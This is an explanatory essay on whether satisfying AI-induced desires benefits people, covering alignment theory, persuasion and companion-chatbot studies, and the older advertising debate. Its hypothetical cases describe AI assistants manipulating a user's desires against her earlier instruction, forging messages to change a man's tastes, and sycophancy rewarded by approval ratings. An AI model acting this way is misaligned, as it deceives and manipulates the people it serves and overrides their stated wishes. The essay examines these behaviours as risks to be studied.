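# When AI changes what people want: induced desires, satisfaction and legitimacy

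## What the question asks

Many of a person's desires are *induced*, meaning that someone or something else acted in a way that produced them. Parents, friends, advertisers and governments all lead people to want things they did not want before. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether satisfying an induced desire does a person any good. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence, because recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or post on a platform) and chat assistants both respond to what their users want and can change it.

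This question arises most directly in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human wishes or values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the field's dominant approach as based on human preferences. One of the known difficulties for this approach is that preferences change, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with a woman called Alice.

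Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks for fast food anyway. Suppose the assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore sets aside her first request, soothes her, and supports her unhealthy eating habits. Alice ends up "truly satisfied" and endorses what the assistant did. But when she made the first request, she might have found this outcome horrifying and the influence manipulative.

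Did the assistant give Alice what she wants? The words bear two readings. They may concern the desires Alice has now: hold those fixed, and bring about the things they are desires for. Or they may concern whatever Alice turns out to want: see to it that, when the time comes, the world and her desires agree. With most tools the difference is idle, since a kettle does little to anyone's taste for tea. An assistant that talks to Alice every day is another matter. If its task is to satisfy her present desires, it has one thing to adjust, the world. If its task is to produce agreement later on, it has two, because her later desires are as much a product of its conduct as the food on her table. Only then can it succeed by changing her. (There is an exception. A person may want, now, to be changed, and in that case changing her is how one gives her what she wants now.)

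### Desires and what satisfies them

A desire is a state of wanting something to be the case. A preference is a desire for one thing over another. Nora may want tea, and she may also want tea more than coffee. Philosophers disagree about what a desire consists in. The most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), is that it is a disposition to do whatever one believes likely to bring about the wanted thing. Rival theories start from pleasure, from a thing's seeming good, or from the way it draws attention. On most of these theories, a desire is for some conceivable state of affairs, and that is enough to say what satisfies it. If Nora wants tea, there is a fact about whether she wants to own a cup or drink one, and whether soon or someday. If she wants to drink one soon, drinking one soon satisfies her desire. *Desire's Own Reasons* states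 the general condition that a desire for x is satisfied "just in case x obtains".

That condition does not mention how the person feels. A father who wants his daughter to be safe abroad may lie awake because he has had no news, although she is safe. His desire is satisfied, but he does not feel satisfied. If she were in trouble and a forged letter told him she was safe, he would feel satisfied although his desire was not. A system scored on how contented its users say they are could therefore raise its score by giving them false reassurance, without satisfying any of their desires.

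The definition also implies that changing a desire to match the world does not satisfy it. Philosophers say that desires and beliefs have opposite *directions of fit*. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas an unmet desire is satisfied only when the world changes to match it. An assistant that changes a person's desire to match the world therefore treats the desire like a belief. It removes the original desire, and if a new one arises for something already at hand, only the new one is satisfied. Alice wanted the assistant to refuse her fast food, and she stopped wanting this without the desire having been satisfied.

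A desire is final (the encyclopedia calls it intrinsic) if the person wants the thing for its own sake, and instrumental if they want it as a means to something else. A desire can be both. For example, a father may want his son to do well for the son's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that the ability to form them is part of what makes us persons. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes has one, and Alice's first request is close to one, since she foresees a desire and wants it to have no effect. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that such wishes are always what they seem. If Harriet says she wants to want less cake, he argues, she already prefers a future with less cake but does not act on that preference.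 On this view, a good assistant would help Harriet act on a desire she already has and would not need to give her a new one.

### Changing a belief and changing a desire

An AI can change what someone wants without changing any of his final desires, the things he wants for their own sake. Suppose a man wants a supplement because he thinks it protects his heart. His assistant shows him good evidence that it does nothing, and he stops wanting it. He has lost an instrumental desire because he no longer holds the belief it depended on. He still has the final desire behind it, say for a long life, and now pursues it better. Few people would object to this. Making him stop caring how long he lived would also end his desire for the supplement, but it would do so by changing a final desire, which is a quite different kind of influence.

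Russell makes a related distinction between preference *update* and preference *change*. An update happens when a person who is unsure of her own tastes learns more about them by trying things. Change comes from something other than evidence about what she prefers, and his extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery.

The story of Alice does not specify how the assistant "soothes" her health concerns. It could persuade her, falsely, that fast food will not hurt her. In that case she still wants to be healthy, and that desire goes unsatisfied even though she feels satisfied. The assistant has deceived her about the means to what she wants, which is bad for familiar reasons but raises no special puzzle about induced desires. Or she could come to care less about her health while fully understanding the risks. Then the desires she ends up with really are satisfied, and the puzzle arises. (If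 her worries were exaggerated, soothing them might just correct a mistake.) Carroll and colleagues do not separate these versions, and they do not need to in their formal model, which combines preferences, beliefs and emotions in a single "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens. But the distinction matters a great deal for whether Alice got what she wants. The rest of this discussion assumes that what she cares about has changed.

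The line between changing beliefs and changing desires is not always sharp, however. Michael Smith has proposed that believing one *would* want something if one were rational tends to produce a final desire for it. If he is right, an assistant could change a person's final desires by persuading her about what a more rational version of herself would want. The two kinds of change can also look the same from outside. An observer who knows only that Alice now orders fast food cannot tell whether she is misinformed or has stopped caring. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a related formal result that nobody can work out both how rational an agent is and what the agent prefers from behaviour alone, without some normative assumptions. Systems that infer desires from clicks face the same difficulty.

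### Three questions

Suppose Alice cares less about her health than she did, eats what she now likes, and is content. This raises three separate questions: whether her later desire is satisfied, whether she is better off, and whether the assistant wronged her or at least failed at the task she gave it. People often confuse these questions, partly because "satisfied" can describe either a fulfilled desire or a contented person.

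The answer to the first question is yes, because Alice wants fast food and gets it. The second, whether she is better off, depends on what makes a life go well. According to the desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied. This helps someone defending the assistant, though they must still settle whether the desire Alice lost counts for anything. The assistant is harder to defend on a theory that counts health itself among the good things in life. Even people who accept the desire-satisfaction theory have reason to keep the two questions apart. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett observes that many of the things people desire seem to lie outside their own welfare. A woman who wants a distant species to survive may get her wish without being any better off. Barrett's remedy is to ask for whose sake a person has the desire,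 since a parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. But if the theory needs this remedy, satisfying Alice's desire does not by itself mean that she is better off.

On the third question, Alice told the assistant to refuse her and it did not, so it failed by the plain terms of her first request. That alone does not show that it wronged her, since an assistant that misheard the instruction would have failed her without wronging her. Whether this assistant wronged her is harder to answer. She did ask for the fast food, and people are entitled to change their minds. The answer depends largely on whether the soothing was manipulation, and philosophers dispute how to define manipulation.

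The answers differ more clearly in another case. A man drinks heavily and does not want to stop. Without telling him, his assistant hides messages from his drinking friends and invents encouraging ones from a swimming club, until he has lost the taste for drink and loves to swim. He swims every morning for thirty years. His later desire is satisfied, and on almost any theory of well-being he is better off. It is also natural to say that the assistant wronged him, because it lied to him for months in order to change his tastes, and pointing to his health and good spirits does not address that complaint.

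An AI can also satisfy a person's present desire and leave their later desires unsatisfied. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to begin, but once he lived as a poet he would be averse to the life. If the assistant does motivate him, it gives him what he wanted most, and it is hard to see how it wrongs him as long as it is honest. Yet his later desires go unsatisfied for as long as he remains a poet, and it is unclear whether he is better off. The case also shows that acting on someone's present desires can change them, since pursuing Derek's ambition destroys it.

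### Where the worry about AI comes from

People have always been able to change one another's desires, but AI raises a special worry about incentives. Russell's explanation for why an intelligent machine would set out to modify human preferences is "To make the preferences easier to satisfy". If developers reward a system to the extent that people's preferences end up satisfied, it can earn the reward either by supplying what people want or by bringing them to want what is easy to supply. Unless the developers add some further condition, the reward is the same either way, so training will favour the second route wherever it is easier and the system is able to take it. This can happen without anyone intending it. Alice's assistant could come to soothe her just because soothing scored better than encouragement, without any view about health or any ill will. Carroll and colleagues, including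 Russell, have since made the incentive precise in a mathematical model.

Russell's example is an algorithm that selects content on social media. Designers typically set it to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what she sees. Russell claims that changing her preferences to make her more predictable, and so easier to get clicks from, is a better strategy than learning what she likes and showing her that. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. The example differs a little from the warning it is meant to support, because getting someone to click is not the same as satisfying her desires, and she may click steadily on things she would rather not have seen. But in both cases the reward depends on the user's state of mind, and the system's actions affect that state.

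*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change them but doubts that existing ones had. It argues that making people more predictable is hard, and that whatever an algorithm gained by it would be too small to detect beside the gains from showing people what they already like to click on. The post also objects to counting every change in behaviour as evidence. An algorithm that introduces someone to a new video channel may leave her wanting to watch the follow-ups, but perhaps only because she now knows the channel exists. The distinction between beliefs and final desires matters here too. To show that a system changes what people want, one has to hold fixed what they know, which is a fairly high bar.

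Russell considers forbidding machines to change human preferences and calls this completely impossible, since any experience can modify a person's preferences, including having a useful household robot. His own proposal for safe AI faces the same difficulty. Its first principle gives the machine a single objective, to maximise the realisation of human preferences, and that phrase has the same two readings as "what we want". In *Human Compatible* he specifies the current preferences of current humans, and he counts it an advantage that machines would then keep up as preferences change. But a machine that keeps up with preferences it has itself altered is in the same position as Alice's assistant. Russell's later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the plasticity of preferences among the open problems, with a philosophical part, how to decide for someone whose preferences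 change, and a practical part, how to keep AI systems from having an incentive to change them.

In 2022, Franklin and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that any attempt to align AI with human preferences is futile if it ignores AI's ability to change those preferences. They called for a new multidisciplinary field, "Preference Science", that would draw on psychology, computer science, economics, marketing, philosophy and law. People who design "nudges" often defend them by saying that they influence only behaviour and leave people's options open. Franklin and colleagues reply that behaviour often comes before preference and produces it. Someone whom a website steers into watching a certain kind of video may come to like it, so a designer who sets out to change only behaviour can also change desires. In a set of slides on recommender systems, Franklin (2022) says that the changes these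 systems cause in users' preferences are often unintended but still suit the systems' owners.

The proposed field would study second-order desires and "preference-change preferences", which are desires about how one's desires come about. The swimmer might be glad to love swimming and still object to having got there through forged messages. The field would also distinguish between preference change as such, permissible change and outright manipulation, with the exact boundaries left for it to work out. The proposal calls for experiments that measure preference itself. According to the proposal, the researchers best placed to run them work inside the companies that hold the data and control the interfaces.

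## What AI systems have been shown to change in people

Much of the evidence comes from researchers outside those companies, who recruited people online and had them talk to a chatbot. Some asked about beliefs or attitudes (how far a person is for or against something), and others recorded what people did. Very few tried to measure final desires. Beliefs, attitudes and actions can all change while final desires stay the same, so it is worth asking whether changed beliefs alone could explain each result.

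### Arguments about policy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Software randomly assigned them a human or an AI persuader, and they did not know which they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

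The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

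Changed beliefs could explain most of this change in people's attitudes to policies. Someone who already wants safer streets can come to support a policy after hearing reasons to think it would make streets safer, without wanting anything new. The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade by supplying information, and the systems' replies averaged 294 words against the debaters' 54. In one version of the experiment, the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. It then made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying its methods. Across all the conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the conversations were.

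Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Some participants may therefore have ended up supporting a policy that does not serve what they want, like the Alice who falsely believes that fast food will not hurt her. Some conversations may also have changed what people cared about, because an argument for a policy can appeal to values as well as facts. The experiments did not measure values separately, so it is unclear whether this happened.

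In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the same policies again, five to ten months after the original conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. We would expect this decay if the conversations had mostly changed beliefs, because people forget facts, but a new desire could also fade. Some changes in belief seem to last longer. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. That experiment measured belief directly, so a change in desire isn't needed to explain the result.

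### Donations and signatures

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves. People gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered them the same choice with another £1 and detected no remaining effect from either conversation.

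A change in belief could easily explain this result too. Most people already want children to be safe and fed, and the AI may have convinced them that their pound would help. They would then have gained an instrumental desire to donate without any change in their final desires. Social pressure is another possible explanation, since a stranger had just spent ten minutes asking them for the money. Under either explanation, the lack of a detectable effect months later is unsurprising.

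However, some evidence suggests that information is not what gets people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI systems encourage them to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The researchers also compared different models and instructions. In the first experiment, where participants said they had learned more, their attitudes to the petition had shifted more (a correlation of 0.87), but they were no more likely to have signed it (−0.15). In the second, telling the AI to give information about the issue changed attitudes the most of the eight strategies tested but produced the fewest signatures.

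The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so it does not show that the AI changed people's desires. Like Russell's Harriet with her cake, these people already had the desire but had not acted on it, and the AI got them to act. Beliefs may also have played a role, since a person can come to think that signing is quick, or that it might work, without feeling that she has learned much. The least effective strategy raised signing by 16.2 points and the most effective by 23.7, so the strategies differed too little for their differences to explain much.

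### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish between *liking* something, the pleasure a person gets from it, and *wanting* it, the motivation to seek it out or carry on with it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a strong pull towards the machines long after he has stopped enjoying them. Wanting in this sense is narrower than desire in general, since a father can want his daughter to be safe abroad without feeling drawn to any activity. But it is important to measure here, because a product could make people want more of it while giving them less pleasure.

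Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this pattern in people's relationships with chatbots. They made an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, seem more or less eager to form a relationship by using a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it produces text. Adding the vector made the model warm, chatty and likely to talk about its feelings, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

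At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the relationship-avoiding versions more. Measures of wanting rose, however. Participants' sadness when conversations ended, which the researchers used as a sign of attachment, grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had used those versions also finished the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. The relationship-seeking versions brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health.

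Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

Changed beliefs could explain part of this. Users of the warm versions came to see the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points on a 100-point scale, and became slightly more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. Someone who has always wanted company and now thinks an AI can provide it has gained an instrumental desire for the AI. But if changed beliefs explained all of it, one would expect the desire to weaken as participants found the AI less engaging and felt less understood over the month, and it did not. This is therefore better evidence than the persuasion experiments provide that contact with an AI can make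 people want something in a way that information does not explain.

It is still not very strong evidence of a new final desire. Sadness at the end of a conversation is an indirect measure of wanting, and most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. The question about future companionship recorded what people intended at the end of the month, not what they later did. Nobody asked whether they wanted an AI companion for its own sake or as a cure for loneliness. The only behavioural measure was whether people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Forty-four percent did, but the rate was not significantly higher for the warm versions as a group than for the cold ones.

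### Training on approval

The same experiment is relevant to an older worry about how developers train chatbots. Developers commonly trained models to produce responses that people rate highly, and by 2023 researchers had found that this can encourage *sycophancy*, in which a model flatters or agrees with the user even when this makes its response less accurate. The worry resembles Russell's about recommender systems, which was hard to test because researchers cannot tell from clicks alone whether a platform has changed what its users want.

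Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking models appeal to people most after a single interaction, which is when people usually give the ratings that developers train on. These ratings overstate how engaging people will find such a model after a month of use. A developer who relies on them could select for warmth that users enjoy less over time but still become attached to. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. This does not show that training on approval caused the increase, since developers may also have chosen to make their products friendlier.

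Ratings from ordinary use raise a similar concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for conversations with Claude that risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. If developers reward a model for approval, they may also be rewarding some behaviour that carries this risk.

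### Handing over value judgements

The main part of that study covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, which a language model sorted so that nobody had to read them. Among other things, Sharma and colleagues looked for users handing moral judgements to Claude. Typically, a user described a quarrel and asked whether she was in the wrong or whether her partner was manipulative. Claude gave a firm verdict, sometimes telling her to leave him, and she accepted it. Users seldom pushed back. Severe cases were rare, occurring in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations, but moderate and severe risks of all kinds were much more common in conversations about relationships.

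It is not known whether any of these users' values changed. The researchers found signs that some people had taken up false beliefs (0.048% of conversations) and that some had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it (0.018%). They found no case where someone had clearly made a value judgement that was not authentically their own. But they could only have found one if the user had said so in the same conversation, and someone who hadn't noticed their values changing could not have done that. It is also often unclear whether a user has asked for a value judgement. "Is he manipulating me?" is partly a factual question about what he is doing, and a wrong answer to that part gives the user a false belief.

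Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied values more directly in an experiment. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes living where they are. Before writing about the second dilemma, three quarters of the participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending an action or arguing for any values, and the instructions named no particular values.

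After each piece of advice, participants read short descriptions of people with various values and rated how similar each person was to them, a standard measure of what someone considers important across situations. Rahman and colleagues used these ratings to compare how much weight participants gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, and to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Relative to participants who had read the text, those who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, a small to medium effect (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, in a session that typically lasted under half an hour.

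Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring final desires, because learning more about a stranger's job offer seems unlikely to make someone describe herself as more ambitious. Still, participants may not have acquired any new desires. The conversation may have brought certain considerations to mind, which then counted for more until something else replaced them. Rahman and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They distinguish the priorities that are active during a particular judgement from underlying values, which normally change over years, and claim to have shifted only the active priorities. The questionnaire also depends on what people believe about themselves, which a conversation could change without changing what they want.

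### How much people change anyway

People change their moral judgements even when no AI is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like how many dependent children they had, how long they had been on the waiting list and how much they drank. Over up to two weeks, 404 people completed at least three sessions, and some cases came up repeatedly. On average, participants changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult.

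Some of this may be noise from tiredness or lapses of attention, and some may be people working out what they think. Some participants relied increasingly on the one or two factors they considered most important. They may have reached a clearer view, or they may have tired of weighing eight factors at once. Keswani and colleagues point out that we cannot tell which from choices alone. If an AI should follow a person's considered changes of mind and ignore her lapses, it needs evidence of why she changed her answer.

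Any claim that an AI changed someone's preferences has to allow for this drift. Suppose an assistant discusses a hard kidney case with a hundred people, and fifteen of them then reverse their answers. This looks like influence, but perhaps fifteen would have reversed their answers in any case. To find out, researchers need a comparison group that answers the same questions at the same times without talking to the assistant. The effect of the assistant is then the difference between two changes:

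effect = (after − before, with the assistant) − (after − before, without it)

Rahman and colleagues calculate their effects this way. A company that tracks how its users' choices change over a year usually has no such comparison group, and the analysis of Claude conversations didn't have one either. Drift in both directions tends to cancel out in an average, so it is less of a problem when an experiment pushes everyone the same way than when the researchers choose each person's direction based on her first answer.

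In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. On average, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were at 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change.

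These effects lasted surprisingly well, considering how far the policy attitudes faded. But very high or very low ratings are often partly due to chance, so the next ratings tend to be closer to the middle whether or not a chatbot intervenes, which is called *regression to the mean*. It would make low ratings rise and high ones fall, and the changes would still be there two weeks later. The neutral condition does little to rule this out, because its ratings started at an average of about 5.5, so rises and falls within it could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. Even so, the sample was small, with only 26 people in the analysis of stricter judgements, and a replication would be useful.

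The experiment measured participants' verdicts on particular acts, not their general values, despite the paper's title. A participant may judge the manager less harshly because the chatbot suggested that the relative had other merits, which would be a change of belief about the case. Participants' views on how severe the punishment should be changed much less consistently, which also makes a deep change in their values less likely.

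### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments shows a lasting change in what people want for its own sake. The follow-up at five to ten months measured attitudes to policies, and the follow-up on donations found no effect. The experiment on value priorities found a change that disappeared within the session. The month-long trial of AI companions comes closest to studying induced desire over time, but it looked at people's desire for the AI itself. It did not establish whether people wanted the AI for its own sake or how long the desire lasted after the conversations stopped.

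A better test would separate desires from beliefs. Researchers could let people talk to an AI for several weeks, then correct any false claims it had made and give a comparison group the same information. If the people who had talked to the AI still wanted different things from the comparison group, their beliefs about the facts would be a much less plausible explanation. The researchers would also need to ask people, months later, what they wanted for its own sake as well as what they had chosen. Repeated contact matters too, since Alice talks to her assistant every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unknown whether further conversations would sustain or compound the effects they found.

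These experiments also don't test the worry about incentives. In the persuasion studies the researchers told the AI what to argue for, and in the companion study they set its warmth by hand. None of the researchers trained a system to keep people satisfied and then checked whether it had learned, like Alice's assistant, to do so by changing their desires.

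## The earlier dispute over desires created by advertising

A soap company is in a similar position to Alice's assistant. It can make money by meeting existing desires for soap or by creating new ones. Much advertising aims to create desires, and economists and philosophers argued about this for decades before AI systems could hold a conversation.

### Galbraith's dependence effect

The best-known criticism comes from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, in *The Dependence Effect* (1958), a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*. As Galbraith describes them, the economists of his day took consumers' wants as given and saw their own task as finding ways to satisfy them. They also denied that anyone could show wants becoming less urgent as people grew richer. On these assumptions, a rich country has as good a reason to produce more as a poor one. Galbraith's argument against this runs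 as follows:

1. In an affluent society, the process of producing goods creates many of the wants that the goods then satisfy.
2. A want is urgent only if it is original with the person who has it. It is not urgent if someone has to contrive it, least of all if the producer of the goods does.
3. Wants that are not urgent do not justify producing the goods that satisfy them.
4. So people's wants do not justify a good deal of what an affluent society produces.

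Galbraith called this dependence of wants on the process that satisfies them the *dependence effect*. Some of these wants arise unplanned, when people see what their neighbours have and want it too. Producers also create wants on purpose, through advertising and salesmanship. Advertisers spent about ten billion dollars in 1956. Galbraith admitted that not all of this money went on creating wants, but he thought the sum was too large for a theory of demand to ignore.

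Galbraith had no objection to odd or frivolous wants. If demons woke a man each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, he wrote, we would have every reason to applaud the effort to supply them. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith also imagined a humanitarian who begged for money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor was knocking people down with his car to keep the beds full.

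The story of the doctor supports Galbraith's conclusion better than it supports his claim about urgency. A pedestrian with a broken leg needs a bed urgently, whoever broke it. But the doctor can't count the full beds in his favour, because without him there would have been no injuries to treat. On this reading, the argument holds even if contrived wants are urgent, because it requires only that someone who creates a want and then satisfies it has not yet shown that anybody gains from the whole process. This fits Galbraith's cautious statement that welfare may be no greater at a higher level of production, if more wants come with the extra goods.

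He also argues that contrived wants are weak. A hungry man doesn't need advertising to make him want food, so people who need persuading cannot want the thing very much. That may be true of how they felt before they were persuaded, but the want may still be important once they have it. Some people, for example, need a lot of persuading to want a medical test that could save their lives.

### Hayek's reply

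The economist Friedrich Hayek, a defender of free markets, replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that people would not want most goods if others did not produce them. He thought that our innate wants are probably only for food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing what other people enjoy. But he argued that if only innate wants were important, all of human culture would be unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before anyone had written one, and Hayek said that his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools try to instil such tastes and even employ writers to help. If contrived wants were worthless, the want for literature would be worthless too, which hardly anyone believes.

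This is a good reply to the claim that urgent wants must be original, but a weaker reply to the story of the doctor. Hayek's example works because we already think literature is worth having. Someone defending poetry lessons would say that poetry enriches her pupils' lives, not that the lessons had created a demand for poetry. So the example shows that creating a want and satisfying it can be worthwhile, but the defence has to appeal to something besides the want.

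There is also a difference between learning a taste from others and acquiring one that a seller designed. Profit alone does not make a taste bad, since novelists want to sell books. But a teacher who chooses poetry because she thinks it will do her pupils good has a reason to stop if it doesn't. A seller has a reason to instil whatever taste pays. When sellers choose the taste, the fact that people have it is therefore weaker evidence that it is good for them. (Tastes that spread without a seller are not always good for people either.)

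Hayek's other argument is more directly relevant to design. "Production creates wants" could mean only that people's surroundings shape their tastes, or it could mean that particular producers determine what particular consumers want. Hayek thought Galbraith had shown only the first. Every producer tries to influence consumers, but so do its competitors, and consumers also follow the example of other consumers. Hayek conceded that if a producer could determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". Part of his case therefore depends on how much power sellers have over what consumers want.

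### Whether advertising takes away autonomy

Later philosophers asked whether consumers who act on these desires are still governing themselves. Arrington defended advertisers in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), and Crisp replied to him in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (1987). Timothy Aylsworth later reviewed their exchange and proposed a refinement in *Autonomy and Manipulation*. The exchange mainly concerns *persuasive* advertising, which works more by suggestion than by information. One of Arrington's examples is Pongo Peach, a colour for lips and nails that Revlon advertised as an "adventure in paradise". Arrington and Crisp both discuss four notions they consider central to autonomy: autonomous desire, rational desire, free choice and control.

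Arrington's account of autonomous desire starts from Hayek's point that an induced desire can still be a person's own. A man who sees an advertisement for the hair dye Grecian Formula 16 may suddenly want to be young again, and that desire may be his own even though the advertisement caused it. Arrington borrows a test from Frankfurt, on which a desire is a person's own if he has a second-order desire to keep and fulfil it. A kleptomaniac's urge to steal fails this test if he wants to be rid of it. Arrington thinks most consumers' desires pass, and cites as evidence his own habit of often buying the same product again without regret.

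Crisp replies that many of us also have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without our knowledge and for no good reason. A desire that an advertiser planted conflicts with that second-order desire, even in someone who likes the product. He is probably right that people feel this way, but like the swimmer with the forged messages, they may object only to how they got the desire and still be glad to have it. A different objection, from the philosopher Richard Lippke, is harder for Arrington to answer. If advertising has taught someone to approve of a consumer lifestyle, his approval of a particular desire shows little, because advertising produced that approval too.

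Arrington considers a desire rational if it is based on relevant information, meaning information that shows the person how to satisfy desires they already have. He doesn't require them to have all the facts, since nobody does. A desire for Pongo Peach can meet this standard. The buyer wants to feel adventurous, and if the colour gives her that feeling, the advertisement told her something true. If it doesn't, she is unlikely to buy it again, and if enough customers feel the same way, the product will disappear. Arrington therefore takes frequent advertising as some evidence that a product works as advertised, an idea he develops from the economist Philip Nelson.

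Crisp agrees that nobody needs all the facts, but he adds that a desire is not rational if someone induced it by techniques that the person cannot accept. In *A World without Advertising* (2012), a post on the Practical Ethics blog, he describes an after-shave that advertisements have linked in his mind with the excitement of surfing. Its smell and price are reasons to choose it, but the link with surfing isn't, and he could not accept it as one if he noticed it. Arrington could answer that the buyer enjoys a thrill when he splashes the after-shave on, which is worth paying for. Crisp says this will not persuade people who value autonomy for its own sake. Even so, it is hard to see what is irrational about someone who sees through the advertisement and still wants the thrill. Crisp's objection is stronger against advertising that works only while the buyer doesn't understand it.

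Arrington and Crisp also disagree about free choice. Arrington says that a person acts freely if he acts for a reason, or if he acts on impulse but would have done otherwise had he known of a good reason to. Suppose television gives a man an urge to buy a Mazda sports car, and he buys it even though he knows this will leave his family dangerously short of food. Arrington calls this compulsion, and he thinks that advertising seldom causes it. Crisp thinks that a choice involves weighing reasons, and that buyers cannot weigh a desire they don't know they are acting on. Aylsworth illustrates this with someone who buys Coca-Cola because he unconsciously associates it with youth. He might put the bottle down at once if his doctor told him to avoid sugar, so he is free by Arrington's standard, but he has misunderstood why he picked it up. It seems best to say that his choice is less free than it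 could be, rather than that he made no choice.

On Arrington's strict definition, one person controls another's action if he intends the action, his intention brings it about, and he means to ensure that all the necessary conditions are in place. A brainwasher controls people in this sense, but a teacher does not, because she leaves a good deal to her students' own interests. Arrington argues that advertisers usually only influence us, because they appeal to desires we already have, such as those for youth, power or adventure. Crisp replies that an evil genius who used mind control to make a man dance a jig would plainly be controlling him, even if the mind control relied on one of the man's existing desires.

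This example works against Arrington's defence of advertisers, but not against his definition of control. He explains that a controller has to supply only the necessary conditions that are missing, which is what the genius does. An advertiser therefore cannot avoid the charge of control by relying on desires people already have. A better defence is that an advertiser takes a chance, because a television commercial goes out to millions of people and the company doesn't know which of them want adventure or what might stop them from buying.

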